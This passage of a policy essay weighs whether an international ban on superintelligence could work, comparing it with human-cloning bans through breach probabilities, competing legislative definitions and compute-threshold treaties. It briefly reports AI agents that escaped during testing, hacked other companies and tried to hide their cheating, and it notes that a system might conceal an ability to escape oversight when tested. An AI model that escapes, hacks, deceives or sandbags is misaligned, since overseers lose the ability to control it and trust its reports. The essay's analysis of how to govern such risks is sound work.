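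Tegmark replies that nobody would win the race. In *The Hopium Wars*, he attacks the "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would build powerful AI quickly and use the lead to contain its adversaries. He distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either crosses the finish line. He told Euronews (2024), "If you manage to go extinct who cares if you're Chinese, French, or American." He thinks AGI is a suicide race because researchers are closer to building it than to controlling it.

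If governments believed this, the incentive to cheat would largely disappear. But the argument depends heavily on how likely they think disaster is. In the Cognitive Revolution debate, Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if nobody regulates AI. His opponent, Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, gave a figure of a tiny fraction of 1%, which he later said he had made up on the spot. Tegmark mentioned that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has talked of 15 to 25%.

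No sane government would race if it put the risk of catastrophe at 90%. If it put the risk at 20% and expected its rival to go ahead, it would face much of the danger whether or not it raced, and holding back would also mean giving up the 80% chance that the winner does very well. Restraint would then make sense only if the government could be confident that its rival was holding back too. The "suicide race" reply therefore doesn't remove the need for verification unless governments are nearly as pessimistic as Tegmark.

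Tegmark is confident that China's leaders are on his side, because they like being in control and would never let a company build something that could overthrow them. His evidence includes a story he heard from Elon Musk, who said he had warned senior Chinese officials in 2023 that a superintelligence would end up running their country, and that many of them had looked glum. Tegmark says China brought in its first AI rules within about a month. The Musk story is second-hand, and the Chinese measures Tegmark cited on Democracy Now! in 2026, such as labels for AI-generated content and limits on AI companions, deal with more ordinary harms. His broader point there is fair, though. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev didn't trust each other either, and their governments still made nuclear agreements because neither wanted a nuclear war.

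In Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI* (2024), he predicted that each country would set safety standards for its own companies, and that the two would then push other countries to sign an AGI moratorium. Two years later there is no such treaty, and the American president still talks about winning the race.

Cloning never put governments in this position. No state is known to have sought a military advantage from it, and it is hard to see what the advantage would have been. Cloned soldiers would take eighteen years to grow and would then need the same training as ordinary recruits, whom a government can conscript today. When states quarrelled over cloning at the United Nations, they quarrelled about embryos, and none of them feared falling behind in cloned births. **The cloning precedent therefore tells us almost nothing about whether a ban can survive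 rivalry between great powers.**

### How many breaches a ban can survive

A ban on cloning can also tolerate more failures than a ban on AGI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that fifty states, companies or rich individuals are able to break a ban, and that each has an independent 1% chance of doing so in any year. Compliance would be high, with each actor breaking the ban about once a century. But over ten years, the fifty actors would have 500 chances to break it, so we should expect about five breaches. The probability of at least one is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%.

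Five cloned children in a decade would be a scandal, but the ban would largely hold. Each further clone would be as hard to make as the last, and governments could punish those responsible. The rule against editing embryos has already survived the births of three edited children in much the same way. But one AGI might be enough to defeat an AGI ban, because its owner could copy it, sell it or let it leak. This isn't certain, because running many copies takes a lot of computing power, and a government could seize the system before it spread.

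| Capable actors | Yearly chance for each | Chance of a breach within ten years | Average wait for the first breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 99.3% | 2.5 years |
| 5 | 1% | 39.5% | 20 years |
| 50 | 0.02% | 9.5% | 100 years |

Reducing the number of capable actors from fifty to five, perhaps by controlling the supply of advanced chips, lowers the risk greatly, but the remaining 39.5% chance of failure is still alarming. To keep the risk below 10% with all fifty actors, each would have to break the ban less often than about once in 4,700 years. Governments cannot count on deterrence alone to achieve that, so they would also have to catch most attempts before they succeeded.

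The most doubtful assumption is that the actors decide independently. In the discussion of Barnett's essay, one commenter gave ten powers a 20% chance each of agreeing to a pause, multiplied these chances and concluded that a worldwide pause was almost impossible. Another objected that the powers would be looking at the same facts, so they would tend to make the same choice. This applies to breaches too. If all fifty actors always moved together, with a 1% chance each year, the expected number of breaches would still be five, but the chance of any breach in ten years would be only 9.6%. A shared fear of AGI could therefore make a breach much less likely than in the table, though a shared belief that somebody had solved the control problem could lead all the actors to abandon the ban at once.

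The example also assumes that the yearly chance stays constant. Barnett expects it to rise, because the price of computing has halved every two or three years since 1945 and better methods keep reducing how much computing training requires. He thinks that even if a ban made chips roughly ten times more expensive, a decade of hardware progress could cancel the increase. An AGI ban would then have to restrain more people each year.

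Campaigners can answer that a ban may be worth having even if it eventually fails. With five capable actors, the first breach comes after twenty years on average, and Tegmark writes in *The Hopium Wars* that beneficial AGI would be worth waiting "another couple of decades" for. If researchers learned to control AGI in that time, the ban would have served its purpose. A cloning ban never had to provide such a delay, because a cloned child born later would be no more or less dangerous to the rest of the world than one born earlier.

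## Defining the banned thing and detecting a breach

If one breach could defeat a ban on AGI, inspectors need to recognise an attempt before it succeeds, so they need to know what counts as an attempt. This is easy with cloning, because a cloned child either exists or doesn't, and a laboratory can settle any dispute by comparing the child's DNA with the donor's. AGI, however, arrives by degrees. Tegmark helped write a paper that scores AI systems against a definition of AGI, and by his account GPT-4 was 27% of the way there and GPT-5 was 57%. If a law used such scores, somebody would have to choose a limit and defend it against a company whose next product scored one point above it.

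### Tegmark against Ball

Tegmark gave those scores in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a late 2025 debate hosted by Shapira. Shapira asked whether governments should ban superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public wants it. Ball answered that a ban would need a law defining superintelligence, and that the definition would probably cover things people want. He imagined a system that had largely solved mathematics, was speeding up other sciences, including AI research, and was better than any human at coding and legal reasoning. He expected such a system by roughly 2030 and didn't think it would necessarily be dangerous. He thought officials would in practice just pick a future model that scared them, for example by allowing GPT-6 and forbidding GPT-7 when GPT-5 was on the market.

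Ball also thought a ban would obstruct the research needed to lift it. He said researchers can learn whether superintelligence is safe only by building at least big parts of it and testing them in a constrained setting. Governments would therefore have to exempt some approved group, giving it a monopoly, which Ball also considered dangerous.

Cloning never raised this problem, because scientists could learn about the dangers by cloning sheep, cattle and monkeys. The closest equivalent in AI is experimenting on weaker systems, but researchers don't know how well the findings apply to much stronger ones. If they apply poorly, Ball is right that the campaigners' condition for lifting the ban can't be met without an exemption.

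Tegmark replied that the law needn't define superintelligence. He said it should treat AI companies like drug companies or restaurants, and make them satisfy independent experts before they sell anything. A company with a very powerful system would have to supply the definitions and numbers to show that it could control the system and that the system wouldn't, for example, help terrorists make biological weapons. If the company couldn't show this, the regulator would turn it down and tell it to come back when it could.

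Ball pointed out that this was a licensing regime rather than a ban, and Tegmark more or less agreed. Ball still doubted that it would work. He said that aviation regulators ask manufacturers for positive statements about parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade, rather than proof that a plane will never crash, and that it is hard to name an equivalent for a system that can do almost anything. He also expected threatened industries to capture the regulator and demand, for example, proof that a model would not put anyone out of work. The host of The Cognitive Revolution, who republished the debate and had signed the statement calling for a prohibition, conceded that turning it into effective policy would not be easy.

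The United States has no federal ban on human cloning, but the FDA requires permission for it, which is close to licensing. So Tegmark can fairly cite the American precedent. But he can't also claim the moral force of the cloning taboo, because he wants companies to compete to be the first to meet the licensing standard and, as he put it, make "a ton of money". That would give investors a reason to keep funding work on superintelligence, whereas no clinic is investing in human cloning in the hope of FDA approval.

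Requiring proof of safety before sale could also come too late. It is enough for a drug, which can't hurt the public while it sits in a laboratory, but the OpenAI agents that hacked other companies in July 2026 escaped during a test, before any sale. Tegmark seems to see this, because elsewhere in the debate he said nobody should be allowed to build superintelligence before it can be controlled, and he cited nuclear reactors, whose owners need permission before construction starts. Requiring a licence to build would address this danger, but the company would then have to prove the safety of a system that nobody had yet tested, which raises Ball's objection about research again.

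### The American bill

Two bills introduced in September 2026 attempt the definition that Tegmark hoped to avoid. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that it would permanently ban two kinds of system: those that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and those that could work out how to wipe out humanity or strip it of power, and then do it. Developers would also have to pause any system trained with 10^25 or more computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. After that, companies building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

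The sponsors changed the definition while drafting the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar released before the full text, described a ban on systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would have banned AGI as well. The later wording is closer to superintelligence, though it might still cover Ball's mathematician, lawyer and programmer.

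Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. It forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The six listed traits include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. The sponsors said in their own press release that today's models can do both. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the list also includes the capacity to deceive humans, which any fluent chatbot arguably has. Schlangen adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

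He seems to be right about the text. The sponsors could answer that the bill is meant to catch dangerous systems already in use. Under their summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep a model by training those capabilities out of it. But Casar also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs. If lawmakers want to keep general-purpose models that help with medicine, they need to redraft a list that can be read to cover nearly all of them. Ball predicted this kind of overreach a year earlier.

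The sponsors base their case on the companies' own admissions. Sanders told reporters that if industry leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. He compared the possible harm to Chernobyl or a pandemic. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that when he first announced the ban, he cited the July attack, in which OpenAI's agents had also tried to hide their cheating. Casar argues against relying on voluntary commitments because no other industry sets its own limits on risk. Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

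Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. In November, Casar said that the new Congress should take up a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, and that some Republicans might support it.

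### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. ControlAI, which employs Leahy, wrote it (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). The draft text would prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in the United Kingdom (ControlAI, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*). The bill would also monitor and restrict the precursors to superintelligence and start negotiations on an international agreement, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026).

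ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a separate measure that Sobel has argued for, defines superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". This handles Ball's example, because a system could solve all of mathematics without being able to do any of those things. But it would be hard to tell whether a system meets the definition. Testers would have to establish that it could escape human oversight without letting it escape, and a system capable of escaping might also be able to hide that ability during the test.

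More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government refused. It is exploring narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November, but bills from individual MPs very rarely become law without the government's help. The bill's main use is probably to pressure ministers before Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027.

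### Banning what does not exist

The bans on human cloning are a good answer to a writer in the magazine Persuasion who objected that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. Germany's law against cloning human embryos was six years old when Dolly the sheep was born, and Britain outlawed cloned births when no one could have produced one. An early ban is also easier to pass, since nobody yet earns a living from the thing it forbids.

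A better version of the objection is that legislators can't describe what doesn't exist. German legislators could describe a human clone in advance because biologists already knew what one would be. Their law forbids creating an embryo with the same genetic information as another person, whatever the method. Even so, some lawyers later questioned whether it covered the Dolly method, since the egg contributes a little DNA of its own. Superintelligence is much harder to describe in advance. Lawmakers can say what it would be able to do, but nobody knows which design will achieve it or what the system will look like a year earlier, when a ban would need to take effect.

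### Catching a breach

The comparison ought to favour the campaigners on detection. Cloning a person would require a fertility laboratory, a supply of eggs and a number of surrogates, all of which exist in ordinary clinics. A pregnancy with a cloned embryo looks like any other, the child would look normal, and nobody would compare its DNA with the donor's without a reason to be suspicious. No inspector caught He Jiankui before his first gene-edited babies were born. Confidence that no human clones exist depends much more on cloning's high failure rate and the likelihood that somebody would talk than on inspection.

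Training a leading AI model, by contrast, takes many thousands of specialised chips in large buildings that use as much electricity as a town. A few companies make the chips and the machines that produce them, so governments could track new chips from the factory. On this point, a ban on AI would be much easier to enforce than a ban on cloning, at least for now.

One weakness is that the chips have many lawful uses. A data centre answering customers' questions looks much the same from outside as one training a forbidden model, and the same chips can do both in a single week. Inspectors therefore need to know what the chips are doing as well as how many there are. The other weakness is that training methods keep improving, as Barnett pointed out, so a fixed limit on computing lets through more capable systems every year.

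*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty of November 2025, tries to deal with both. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the American bill's pause begins. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 could go ahead under monitoring. The limit for further training of an existing model would be lower, at 10^23, because such training can make the model much more capable. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips would have to keep it in a registered facility where inspectors could check its use.

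The figure of 16 chips looks absurdly strict until one does the arithmetic. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at best, and real training gets perhaps half of that. Sixteen of them would therefore take about four years to reach the treaty's ceiling. Now suppose, purely for illustration, that better algorithms halve the computing needed every year, and take a system that needs 10^25 operations today:

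| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 40 years |
| 5 | 3 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 10 | 10^22 | 2 weeks |

After five years the system would be under the treaty's ceiling, and after ten it would barely reach the monitored range. Governments could keep lowering the limits, but they would soon have to inspect gaming computers.

That is why the treaty also restricts research. It would prohibit work that advances AI towards superintelligence, including more efficient training methods, and work that would make the treaty harder to verify. Verification would rely on measures such as interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. But developing an algorithm takes even less equipment than cloning an embryo, and a few clever people could do it with a whiteboard and a modest number of chips. **The research restrictions, which keep the chip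 limits useful, are therefore at least as hard to police as cloning.** A secret algorithm would still need hardware to run on, though, so the chip controls and the research controls support each other.

The treaty's ceiling is far below the computing power that GPT-4 is thought to have needed, so companies could keep offering existing models but could not train new ones on anything like the present scale. Sixteen H100s cost around half a million dollars, so universities and medium-sized firms would face inspection along with the largest companies. Governments would have to let foreigners check data centres that hold commercial and military secrets. A large part of ordinary computer science would become illegal. Some countries outlawed research cloning, but that affected a small number of laboratories, and AI research employs far more people. The drafters believe the treaty would be technically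 sufficient if countries adopted it today, but they accept that the political will doesn't exist and that further progress in AI could make the plan less effective.

### Where the permitted activity ends

Cloning regulators also had a natural place to draw the line. A research embryo can become a child only if someone deliberately transfers it to a womb, so a law can prohibit that step. Countries still failed to agree on a UN treaty because they disagreed about whether research cloning was moral, but everybody knew which side of the line an experiment fell on.

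Even in embryo research, regulators have sometimes had to draw a line through a gradual process. Britain lets scientists keep human embryos in the laboratory for no more than 14 days. An embryo doesn't change suddenly on the fifteenth day, but days are easy to count, and the rule has lasted for decades. A compute threshold is the same sort of compromise, and the campaigners could reasonably defend it on those grounds. However, an embryo on day 14 is no more developed now than it was in 1990, while the AI system that 10^25 operations can produce becomes more capable each year.

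Tegmark's distinction between controllable tools and superintelligence is easy to apply to AlphaFold, which does only one job. It is harder to apply to the general models that most customers use, which write code, give legal advice and help with AI research. A developer can turn one of these into something more dangerous by continuing the same work, without a separate step like transferring a cloned embryo.

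Ball would avoid having to draw the line by regulating uses. Officials inspect a restaurant, he said, without regulating the computers that helped deliver its ham. To prevent engineered pandemics, he would have DNA synthesis companies screen their customers' orders. Regulating uses is sensible for harms that have to pass through a physical bottleneck, but it would do little about a system that nobody could control, which is the danger the ban is meant to prevent.

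Recursive self-improvement may be AI's closest equivalent to transferring a cloned embryo to the womb, and Casar's skinny bill would draw the line there. It is an activity rather than a level of intelligence, and inspectors could look for it inside a small number of companies. But it too comes in degrees. Schlangen cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research and development. People at Anthropic still direct that research, so Casar's bill would have to specify how much of the work people must keep doing themselves.
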